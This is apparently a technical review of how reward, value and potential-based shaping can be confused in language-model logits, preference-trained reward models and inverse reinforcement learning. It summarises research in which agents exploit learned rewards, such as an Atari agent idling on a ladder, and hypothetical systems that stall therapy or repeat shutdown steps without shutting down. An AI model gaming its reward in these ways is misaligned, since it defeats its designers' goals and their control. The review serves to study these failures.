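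- On preferences from four professional domains, they put a description of the domain in the prompt. With the academic description, accuracy was 76.9% on academic pairs and 52.6% on entertainment pairs. With the entertainment description, it was 30.4% and 72.1%.
- They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with its own endogenous reward. Its average over five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.

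The lead of 0.1 points on RM-Bench means little. The method averages 71.5 across the four subjects and 70.2 only across the three difficulty levels. It scored 84.7% on chat, against 69.5% for the best trained model, but scored lower than that model on maths, code and safety. Still, it matched a trained reward model without using any preference data, which is an achievement.

None of these results depends on the offsets. The accuracy tests compare complete responses to the same prompt, so models A and B would get identical scores. In the maths experiment, the offsets can't change which policy is best, although they might affect how fast the model learns if it receives its reward token by token. The tests therefore support using the log-probability to judge complete responses, but they don't show whether the reward for a single token means anything.

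The domain test also makes it harder to read the reward as a fixed aim. With the entertainment description, the method rejected the preferred academic response in about 70% of cases, even though the weights had not changed. The reward is computed from log-probabilities, which depend on the prompt as well as the weights.

Length may also matter, because a token's log-probability is never above zero and longer responses therefore tend to have lower totals. At an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, 100 tokens give −20 and 200 tokens give −40. In the example that Li and colleagues print from the maths experiment, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. A reward that favours short, predictable text could produce this change without separately measuring whether solutions are correct.

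### Does training fix the offsets?

A defender of the token rewards can point out that the operator is one-to-one. If γ and the value after the end are fixed, each Q gives exactly one reward, and each reward comes from exactly one Q. *B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a closely related operator. A trained network's logits therefore determine exactly one endogenous reward, and perhaps training settles on offsets that mean something.

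*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind. It argues that the softmax fixes the potential because it has to normalise the probabilities at every step, and that the recovered reward is therefore unique and the smallest that fits the data. But the softmax turns scores of (2, 1) and (5, 4) into the same probabilities, so normalising them does not fix the potential. Models A and B fit the same data and give different rewards, so they can't both give the smallest.

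However, the training rule given by Chen and colleagues suggests that next-token training does not directly adjust the offset. The gradient for each logit is proportional to the model's probability for the token minus its frequency in the data. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.731 and a frequency of 0.8, the gradients are −0.069 for "Yes" and +0.069 for "No". Training raises the "Yes" logit and lowers the "No" logit by the same amount, so their average stays the same. If the model stored its logits in a table, next-token training would therefore never change the offset. In a network, the offsets do move, but only as a side effect of all states sharing the same weights.

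Other parts of training could favour particular offsets. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to pull the average of the last layer's weight lists towards zero, which pulls the average logit in each state towards zero too. If the average logit reached zero, the logits in our example would be 0.5 and −0.5, with a soft value of 0.81. But this value would depend only on how unequal the next token's probabilities are, so it would contain no further information about the later text, which a state value is supposed to predict.

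A training objective can also link the values of successive states directly. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewrites a form of inverse reinforcement learning as ordinary next-token training plus a temporal-difference term. Such a term can make one offset better than another, so the choice of offset then depends on the term the researchers added.

### Fixing the offsets with an outside reward

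Two groups wanted to use logits as action values and first had to deal with the offsets. Yu and colleagues trained a model to write programs. They took the advantages from the logits and noted that the state value "can thereby be an arbitrary function", since the softmax doesn't depend on it. So they froze the advantages and trained a separate state value on a reward of 1 for a program that passed all the tests, −0.3 for one that failed any, −0.6 for one that couldn't run and −1 for one that didn't compile. Then they fine-tuned the action values on the same reward.

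The reward recovered from these values helped identify correct programs. Yu and colleagues generated 512 programs for each problem in MBPP, a set of programming problems, and ranked them by their total recovered reward. The top-ranked program was correct 20.1% of the time, about 6.6 percentage points above the rate without ranking.

Even here, the state values contribute little to the ranking directly. Yu and colleagues used a γ of 0.999. With that γ and a value of zero after the end, the undiscounted total reward is the sum of the advantages, the value of the problem statement, and one thousandth of each later state value. Training on test results also changed the advantages, and these may account for most of the gain.

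Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, fine-tune language models with an outside reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. They first consider an outside reward that is always zero. The original model is then already optimal, so training should leave it unchanged. Training with the raw logits can still change it, because the loss for each token is proportional to (γV(s') − V(s))², which is usually above zero. For "Yes" and a full stop, with γ and the penalty's weight both set to 1, the loss is 5.4 in model A and 37.2 in model B. Training would alter both models, and model B more strongly, even though there is no reward to learn from.

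Their remedy is potential-based shaping. They subtract the original model's soft values, so that the loss starts at zero when there is no reward. The solution then satisfies

r(s,a) = β[Q(s,a) − Q₀(s,a)] − γβ[V(s') − V₀(s')]

where Q₀ and V₀ come from the original model and β is the weight of the penalty. An observer who has both models and knows β and γ could recover the outside reward exactly, provided that training reached this solution. The offsets in the final logits alone wouldn't be enough, because they still include those of the original model.

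Clavier and colleagues tried the method on a 5 by 5 grid with a reward of 4 along the way and a reward of 3 at the end. It consistently found both rewards, while two methods that learned only from the scores of whole paths missed the one along the way. An outside reward can make the offsets meaningful, but the information comes from the trainer's reward and includes any shaping term the trainer put into it.

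### A unique reward is not a unique aim

The operator turns model B's logits into exactly one reward, but that reward can't show that the extra 3 reflects anything model B is trying to do. The softmax removes the offset before the model picks a token, and the next generation step receives the chosen token but not its logit, so the offset doesn't affect anything the model writes.

In this respect, an offset is weaker evidence about aims than a value signal in the hidden states. When Xu and colleagues set the model's value neurons to zero, its maths scores fell, whereas setting the offset to zero would not change the model's behaviour.

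A particular network's offsets might still correlate with something interesting, such as the chance of a correct answer, because they are computed from the same hidden states. Researchers could check this on labelled problems, as they would with a probe. Any correlation they found would be specific to that network and wouldn't follow from the mathematics of the operator.

### What remains after removing the potential

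The method Chen and colleagues propose doesn't use the soft values whose uniqueness they defend. They add a shaping term whose potential is V(s) minus a penalty for how far the current model's token probabilities are from a consensus of its own successful solutions. The V terms in the shaping cancel those in the endogenous reward, which leaves the log-probability plus the change in the penalty.

They make this change because they think the endogenous reward favours text that resembles the training data over sound reasoning, a tendency they call mimetic bias. They report that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scores 46.2% on the MATH benchmark as a base model, 53.9% with the endogenous reward and 65.2% with their own method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new potential, because their method also keeps only solutions that pass a check of the final answer and adds a loss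 that pulls the logits towards the consensus. Removing only the potential lowered the score to 58.4%.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) uses the log-probability directly as the reward for open-ended writing and analyses the resulting bias towards predictable words, which it calls triviality bias. A word with a probability of 0.99 gets a reward of −0.01, while a word with a probability of 0.05 gets −3.0, however well it fits the story. This bias comes from the log-probability itself, so no choice of offsets would remove it. The paper proposes correcting it by comparing a general model with one trained on good examples of the genre.

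### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

Researchers also compute rewards from the probabilities that models trained on human preferences assign to responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden state at the end of a response by a list of weights to get a score. An implicit reward model instead computes the reward as β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability of the response under the trained model and π_ref is usually its probability under the model before training. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but earlier studies had found that implicit models tend to rank new responses less accurately.

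Razin and colleagues show that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which rules out one suggested explanation. If training raises the probability of a correct response from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, the response's reward is 2.3β, but the model will still almost never write it. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every node once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but it produced no correct routes.

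Their explanation is that implicit models rely more on the particular words in a response. Suppose training teaches both models to prefer "The film is great". The hidden state for "The movie is superb" is probably similar, so the explicit model's score for it rises too. The implicit model's reward depends on the probabilities of "movie" and "superb", which training may have left unchanged or even lowered.

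In experiments with six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that implicit models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

This explanation does not involve potentials. An implicit reward is computed from probabilities, from which the softmax has already removed any offset. Both designs also learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so any constant that depends on the prompt cancels.

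The finding may still matter for the endogenous reward, whose total is a log-probability plus a constant of this kind. Razin and colleagues studied models trained on preferences, so their result may not apply to this reward. One could test this directly by paraphrasing the preferred responses in RM-Bench and measuring how much of the 70.2% remains.

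## Reward models that learned value or advantage instead of reward

The explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' study learn their scores from people's choices between responses. Developers who use such a model train an agent to maximise the score, assuming that it measures reward. But people comparing two behaviours may well consider what each is likely to lead to. If they do, the score includes their estimates of value, and the agent is trained to maximise those estimates as if they were reward.

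### What people compare

In the method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model gives each step a number, and the numbers in each segment add up to S₁ and S₂. The predicted probability that the person picks the first segment is

P = 1/(1 + exp(S₂ − S₁))

If one segment's total reward is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it. If the difference is 4, the predicted chance is 98%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit people's choices. This method assumes that people judge a segment by its partial return, which is the reward collected within it.

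*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) gives an example where this seems implausible. An agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the method predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

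Knox and colleagues think people judge segments by their regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The regret of one step is the negative of its optimal advantage. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it was. The model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time. In earlier work, the same group found that regret explained a set of human preferences better than partial return did.

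### Advantage used as reward

Suppose people choose by regret, but developers fit a reward model that assumes they choose by partial return. The numbers that best fit the choices are the optimal advantages A*(s,a), which the developers then use as the reward.

Using exact advantages as the reward does no harm, because they are the original reward shaped with Φ = V*, as in one column of the corridor table. Knox and colleagues add that the discount factor then stops mattering. Every later state is worth 0, so the agent in the corridor would go forward even with γ = 0. As before, though, nobody could tell from these numbers where the prize is.

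Using advantages as reward can also speed up learning. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues learned an approximate advantage function from 100,000 simulated preferences and then trained agents on it. These agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, and agents trained on the exact advantages learned faster still. The comparison does not include the effort of obtaining 100,000 preferences.

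Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chat assistants. Developers of several well-known assistants trained a reward model to score single responses, then trained the assistant as if each response ended the conversation, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a response can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for those effects, and the same training code is correct. Knox and colleagues didn't test this reinterpretation on a language model. If it is right, the best response in a conversation going badly should score as high as the best response in one going well.

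### How errors create loops worth repeating

A learned advantage function is only approximate, and if both segments in every pair have the same length, a constant error at every step is undetectable from the data. Adding a constant to every step changes S₁ and S₂ equally, so the predictions stay the same.

But such a constant can keep an agent in the corridor forever, as adding 1 to every reward did. If the learned advantages are all 0.2 too high, an agent collects 0.54 by walking from A to G and 1.19 by staying at A forever. An agent that picked the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without adding up later rewards, would still walk straight to G.

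Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. In a deterministic task without discounting, an agent that finds a loop with positive total reward will repeat it and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it ought to continue. When exact advantages are used as the reward, no loop has a positive total, because no advantage is above 0.

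To test this, Knox and colleagues gave each learned function to two agents. One treated it as a reward and maximised the total, while the other picked the highest-scoring action in each state. They expected the first agent to do worse when loops led it away from the optimal behaviour and better when they led it there. They ran 1,080 comparisons in 90 small grid worlds, varying the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the choices included random noise.

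The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of the other 75, and both agents were close to optimal in the last two. These results are less conclusive than they look, because the worlds had only 3 to 10 cells and Knox and colleagues seem to have formed the hypothesis by studying the same 90 worlds.

They also partly remedied the problem of the invisible constant by letting segments continue after the end of an episode, with the agent resting in the final state for a reward of 0. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between a best action and resting, since neither involves a mistake, so comparing the two pulls the learned number for the best action towards 0. In 30 larger grid worlds, including these extra steps brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.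 Without them, agents that used the learned function as a reward performed poorly.

Subtracting the highest learned number in each state from every number in that state removes the problem completely, and doing so made the two agents perform equally well in the 90 small worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against the subtraction because it could change the best behaviour if people had actually chosen by partial return.

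Picking the action with the highest number in each state carries the same risk. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a world with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying gives a small negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero reward. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of -1. If people judge single steps by their immediate reward, they will prefer moving over staying when in the good state. A learner that treats these preferences as based on advantage will rate moving above staying and leave the good state.

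So the same learned numbers can call for different uses, depending on how people made their choices.

### A proxy that pays for the means

The harmful loops in Knox and colleagues' experiments came from errors in the learned advantages. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a reward that can create such a loop even when people's values have been learned perfectly.

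Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The agent can stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with probability ε.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal.
- In the terminal goal, the reward is M, and the next step always takes the agent back to the common state.

This "terminal goal" is where people want the agent to go, but the task doesn't end there. The agent keeps cycling through the task, and people judge it by its undiscounted average reward per step.

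Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. An agent that reaches the instrumental state and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the agent is trained on a proxy reward that is 1 in the instrumental state and matches the true reward everywhere else. Going round earns (1 + 20)/102 = 0.21 per step on the proxy, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. Any proxy reward above 0.2 in the instrumental state would have the same effect.

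The proxy's mistaken reward is small compared with the prize of 20, but the agent can collect that reward on every step and the prize only about once in a hundred steps.

### The degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues define how far a proxy r̂ has mixed reward with value. It conflates the two with degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because neither rescaling all rewards nor adding the same amount to each changes which policy has the best average. With β = 1, the proxy is the value function itself.

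Since the task never ends, V* here is a relative value. It adds up how far later rewards are above or below the best average of 0.19. Only differences between states matter, so we can set the common state to 0:

| | Common state | Instrumental state | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Relative value | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 |
| Proxy with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The instrumental state is worth almost as much as the terminal goal, because an agent that has reached it has finished the long wait and is one step from the goal. With β = 0.1, the proxy is almost the same as the one that gave a reward of 1 in the instrumental state.

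Theorem 1 concerns a proxy whose degree of conflation is always at least some fixed positive amount, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy's average earns a true average of −1.

The proof works whenever M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3, where β is that fixed amount. For β = 0.1, the proof needs a prize above 900, but the failure can start with a much smaller one. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, staying becomes better at a β of about 0.06. When ε is small and M is large, this threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so a prize of 1,000 and an ε of 0.001 would lower it to about 0.002. A larger prize makes the example more fragile because it raises the value of the state just before the prize.

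Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Setting ε to 1 removes the first property. A round then takes three steps and earns 21/3 = 7 per step on the proxy that gives a reward of 1 in the instrumental state. Staying there still earns only 1 per step, so the agent goes round as it should. Without the second property, for example if the agent couldn't stay in the instrumental state, it couldn't collect the mistaken reward repeatedly.

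### How a reward model can learn value

A proxy like this could come from a designer who rewards progress or from people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward inside the segment plus the value they expect from its last state onward.

They prefer the bootstrapped return to regret partly because people can be wrong about the environment. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid and mistakenly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. This person may prefer a segment in which the robot goes left. A learner that interprets the choice as an advantage and assumes the person knows the grid will conclude there is a large reward on the left. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to the person's expectations.

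The two accounts often predict the same choices for someone who understands the environment. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a segment's bootstrapped return equals its total advantage plus the value of its first state, up to a constant that depends on the segment's length. Two segments of equal length that start in the same state therefore differ by the same amount in bootstrapped return as in total advantage.

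The reward model's inputs determine what it learns from such choices. A model that receives both the state and the action can represent the advantage of each action, but one that receives only the current state can fit the choice only by giving a higher number to the state the better action leads to.

Theorem 2 covers this second case, in which people compare pairs of single transitions from the same state and choose by bootstrapped return. Developers have unlimited data and fit one number to each state, assuming that people choose by partial return. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the people's value function plus a constant.

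In the proof, people judge a transition from s₀ to s₁ by r(s₀) + V(s₁), while the reward model scores it as r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁). Both compared segments start at s₀, so the s₀ terms cancel. The reward model can therefore match people's choices only if r̂ differs between any two compared next states by exactly as much as V does.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, assuming that people know the optimal values. The agent trained on the learned reward ends up with a true average of −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

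M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.01, this needs only a prize above about 1.01, barely more than the cost of fetching it.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption. People choosing between arriving in the instrumental state and remaining in the common state would pick the second about once in 120 million times, so no real dataset could measure the gap of 18.63. But the failure doesn't depend on measuring that gap accurately. If the reward model learns the much smaller gap of 1.19 between the instrumental state and the terminal goal, the agent will stay in the instrumental state as long as the model scores it more than about 0.012 above the common state.

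The restriction to single transitions matters more, because in a longer segment people count the reward for every step but add the expected value only once, at the end. Marklund and colleagues say the learned reward will then mix reward and value, and severe misalignment will follow, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover this case.

### A value and a difference of values

Knox and colleagues found that a reward containing people's values can leave the best behaviour unchanged, while Marklund and colleagues found that it can produce the worst behaviour possible. The results are consistent because the first reward is an advantage, which contains the difference between the values of two successive states, whereas the second is a proxy that includes the value of a single state.

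Here is what each kind of reward pays per step in the three-state example:

| Training reward | Going round | Staying in the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| True reward + V(s') − V(s) | 0.19 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.19 |
| True reward + 0.1 × V(s) | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| V(s) alone | 0.38 | 18.63 |

When the training reward includes the difference, the agent gains 18.6 on entering the instrumental state and 1.2 on entering the terminal goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, for a total of 0 over a round. If it stays in the instrumental state, the difference is 0 on every step. The total would still be 0 if we multiplied the difference by a thousand, so the added term can't make any loop more attractive.

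The value itself has no such deduction, so an agent that receives 0.1 × V(s) gets 1.86 on every step it spends in the instrumental state and keeps all of it. Because this is not potential-based shaping, it can change the best policy even when the values are perfectly accurate.

If a designer knows the true reward and adds a difference computed from a bad estimate of V, the optimal policies don't change, because any function of the state can serve as a potential. Errors in a learned advantage can change them, because the advantage combines the reward and the difference in one number, and its errors need not cancel around a loop. In this example, staying in the common state has an advantage of −0.19. If the reward model overestimated that number by 0.2 and got the others right, the agent would stay in the common state forever. A reward model that learned V can make the wrong policy optimal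 even if its estimates are exact.

As with the state values in the corridor, an observer can't tell from the numbers alone which of these quantities a reward model has learned. If scores of 0, 18.6 and 19.8 for the three states are rewards, people like the instrumental state nearly as much as the terminal goal. If they are optimal values, the inverse Bellman step, adjusted for average reward, gives 18.6 − 19.8 + 0.2 = −1 for the instrumental state, so people put up with it only to reach the terminal goal. To choose between these readings, the observer needs to know how people made their comparisons.

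### The agent on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues take their main example of this failure in a real system from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. They trained the reward models on up to 6,800 comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The reward models took the screen as input, but not the agent's action.

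In a separate experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than the original. The model's predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A video linked in the paper shows the agent staying at the top of the ladder instead of going on. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the published version of their article, point out that the predicted reward is high as the agent climbs, which suggests that the reward model had conflated reward and value. Both of their conditions seem to hold, since the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely but can't keep completing the level.

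The cause may be different from the one in Theorem 2. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that judged clips only by the points scored in them, not by what might follow, and the frozen reward models were probably trained on these comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues blame the model's imprecise timing of rewards. Suppose a clip shows the agent spending one step at the top of the ladder and then taking the key. A model that gives 1 for the key predicts the same total as one that gives 0.5 for each step there and 0.5 for the key. But under the second model, an agent that stays at the top of the ladder for 25 steps collects 12.5.

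In both explanations, the learned reward resembles a value function because it is high in a state that usually comes just before a success. But better-informed or more careful judges would not remove the timing error. Clips of the agent on the ladder without getting the key could help. Online training supplied such clips, and the exploit didn't persist when Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned.

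Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human judges are closer to what Marklund and colleagues have in mind. They told the contractors who judged the clips to consider only the outcome visible in each one, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which produced "reward pits" where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. Hitting the ball and exploring are both means to a higher score, but the reward model rewarded them for their own sake.

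### Examples that nobody has observed

Marklund and colleagues imagine two further examples. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer periods. A reward model trained on choices between therapy transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient would stop coming, so an AI that maximised this reward might keep asking the patient to resist for short periods and never move on to longer ones.

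In the second example, people want an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown would then have instrumental value, and a reward model might reward them. The system could collect more reward by repeating those steps without ever shutting down. Marklund and colleagues do not describe any system that has done this.

They also say that their definition of conflation is probably "too restrictive to hold in real settings", because it requires the same mixture of reward and value in every state. A real reward model might overrate the top of one ladder and get most other states right. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

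The failure can occur without the exact mixture. In the three-state example, the proxy only has to give slightly too much reward in one state where the agent can stay. In a larger environment, developers would have to find out whether the trained agent can reach such a state and stay there, which is hard to tell from the reward model alone.

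## Systems built to keep reward and potential apart

The reward models in the last section had a single output that combined reward and expectation. Other systems have separate outputs for the two, or a rule for removing the potential afterwards. Each relies on an assumption that we can't infer from the agent's behaviour.

### A learned reward with its own shaping term

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as AIRL, which trains a learner against a classifier. The classifier looks at single steps and estimates whether the expert or the learner took them, and the learner earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. The estimated probability that a step came from the expert is

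D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the learner's probability of the action and f is a function that the classifier learns. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, D is one half for every step, so f = log π(a|s). For an expert that gets the entropy bonus with a weight of 1, this is the advantage.

An unrestricted f therefore ends up as the true reward shaped with V*, which doesn't show where the prize is. Fu and colleagues build f from two networks instead:

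f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The second and third terms have the form of a shaping term with potential h, which leaves g to hold the reward. At the end of training, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V* plus a constant, provided that:

- the expert is optimal for its reward plus the entropy bonus, and training has reached the point where the classifier can only guess
- the true reward depends only on the present state, and so does g
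- every action has a certain outcome
- chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state

The proof equates two expressions for the expert's advantage, g(s) − h(s) + γh(s') and r(s) − V*(s) + γV*(s'). Each is the sum of a part that depends only on the current state and a part that depends only on the next state. If all the states are linked, the next-state parts can differ only by a constant. So h equals V* up to a constant, and therefore g equals r up to a constant.

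A chessboard shows why the links matter. An agent that must move one square up, down, left or right on every turn alternates between white and black. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones adds −1 to the reward on every white square and 0.9 on every black one. Both amounts depend only on the present square, so they could end up in g. If the agent may also stay where it is, it can reach both colours from the same square. The amount added then depends on the next square as well, so it can no longer end up in g.

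The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the split as only approximate if g can depend on the action or if outcomes are random.

### What AIRL returns in the corridor

Suppose that, ignoring the entropy bonus, f has learned the corridor's exact advantages. One solution has g = 0 at A, B and C, and h = 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 1.11 at A, B, C and G. A state-only reward can't depend on the step through the door, so the reward comes from being in G instead. It arrives one step later, so it has to be 1/0.9 = 1.11 to be worth 1 at C.

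AIRL returns the same g and h for all four training rewards in the corridor table, because all four have the same advantages. In each case, g is zero for the key and h gives the key's instrumental value. Even for the agent whose critic outputs 5 at B, h is 0.9 there. AIRL has found the values that would go with a state-only reward, whatever the agent's own critic contains.

The constant can matter too. Subtracting 1.11 from every h and 0.111 from g at A, B and C leaves f unchanged, but g is then −0.111 everywhere in the corridor and G has a value of 0. On the original reading, the agent wants what is in G, whereas on the new one it dislikes every step in the corridor and would be glad of any way out.

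### Transfer to a changed maze and a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards still worked after the environment changed. They began with random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, in which acting in one state gave a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new agents on each reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other did only slightly better than acting at random.

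In a small maze, the expert had to go around a wall on the left, but in the test the opening was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The expert ran forwards on four working legs, and the researchers then shrank and disabled the two front legs. Averaged over five runs, a new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 and learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Copying the expert's policy with an imitation method scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method that judged whole trajectories scored −43.4, even with a state-only reward.

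The learned reward carried over much better than the alternatives but fell well short of the true one. Restricting g to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with an unrestricted g and 891.9 with a state-only g. The usual reward in this task includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only g can't represent directly, and this may explain part of the drop.

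The method in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It first trains a model to imitate the expert's actions, then finds action values whose slopes match that model. The slopes are how the value changes as the action changes, so adding the same number to every action value in a state doesn't change them. The method therefore needs a separate stage to infer an offset for each state before it can compute a reward. Any offsets would fit the expert's choices, so this stage has to use something other than those choices to pick them. The method trains two to three times faster than the fastest rival methods in most of the tests, with rewards of similar or better quality.

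### One critic for each named reward

A designer who writes the reward function already knows its parts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses this knowledge to train a critic with one output for each part. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the parts include a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and shaping rewards for staying upright, approaching the pad and slowing down. Each output learns only from its own part of the reward. The outputs add up to the ordinary action value.

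Suppose the corridor's designer does this for the training reward with Φ(B) = 0.5 and labels the prize and the shaping term separately:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize critic | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Shaping critic | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.81 | 0.4 | 1 |

The shaping critic's values equal the negative of the potential, for any potential and any policy. An observer with the labels can therefore tell the potential apart from the reward, which an ordinary critic's values don't allow.

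MacGlashan and colleagues also measure a component's influence, which is how far the agent's preferred action would move if the designer removed that component. They use an estimate that takes less computation, based on one small improvement to the action. At B, the shaping critic gives −0.5 both for going forward and for staying, so its influence is zero. Any potential-based component has zero influence once its critic is accurate. A component can therefore have large values and no influence, which is another reason not to judge its importance by the size of its values.

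The reverse inference is less safe, since a component may have little influence only because another outweighs it. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate such a case, in which the agent would head for the weaker component's peak if the designer removed the stronger one.

All of this depends on how the designer labels the parts of the reward. Another designer could take the same training reward and call the 0.45 for reaching B a "pick-up bonus" and the −0.5 and −0.05 at B a "carrying cost". At A, the pick-up critic would then value going forward 0.045 more than staying, and the carrying critic would value it 0.045 less. The agent would be the same, but the second designer would report two opposing motives instead of a shaping term with no effect. If the environment supplies only the total reward, there are no separate targets for training the outputs.

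A label also doesn't separate ends from means, since the prize critic's 0.9 at B doesn't show when the reward will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by also splitting each component's value by the step on which the reward arrives. From B, the prize component would then be 0 for the next step and 0.9 for the step after. An observer with labels and arrival times could tell that the key is only a means to the prize.

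*Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component's value by a weight that the user can change during or after training. Setting the shaping component's weight to zero would not change the corridor agent's choices. Changing the weight of a component that affects behaviour is less straightforward, because the stored values are based on the agent continuing to act as it did when it learned them.

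Training several critics is also harder than training one. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm in the simplest way, and the adapted version did significantly worse than the original across eight environments. After two corrections it did slightly better overall, although its results varied more. One changed how the algorithm guards against overestimated values, and the other balanced conflicting updates from different reward components. A developer who knows the parts of the reward can therefore have separate values with little loss in performance, but an outsider can't add them to a finished agent.

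### Choosing one reward from each family

Without labels, an observer can still put every reward into a standard form, so that two rewards which differ only by a potential become identical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this to compare rewards without training an agent on each. Their measure, EPIC, replaces R(s,a,s') by

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

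where the states S and S' and the action A are drawn at random from distributions that the user picks. Any potential in R appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. EPIC then correlates the two standard forms, which removes differences of scale, and turns the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1.

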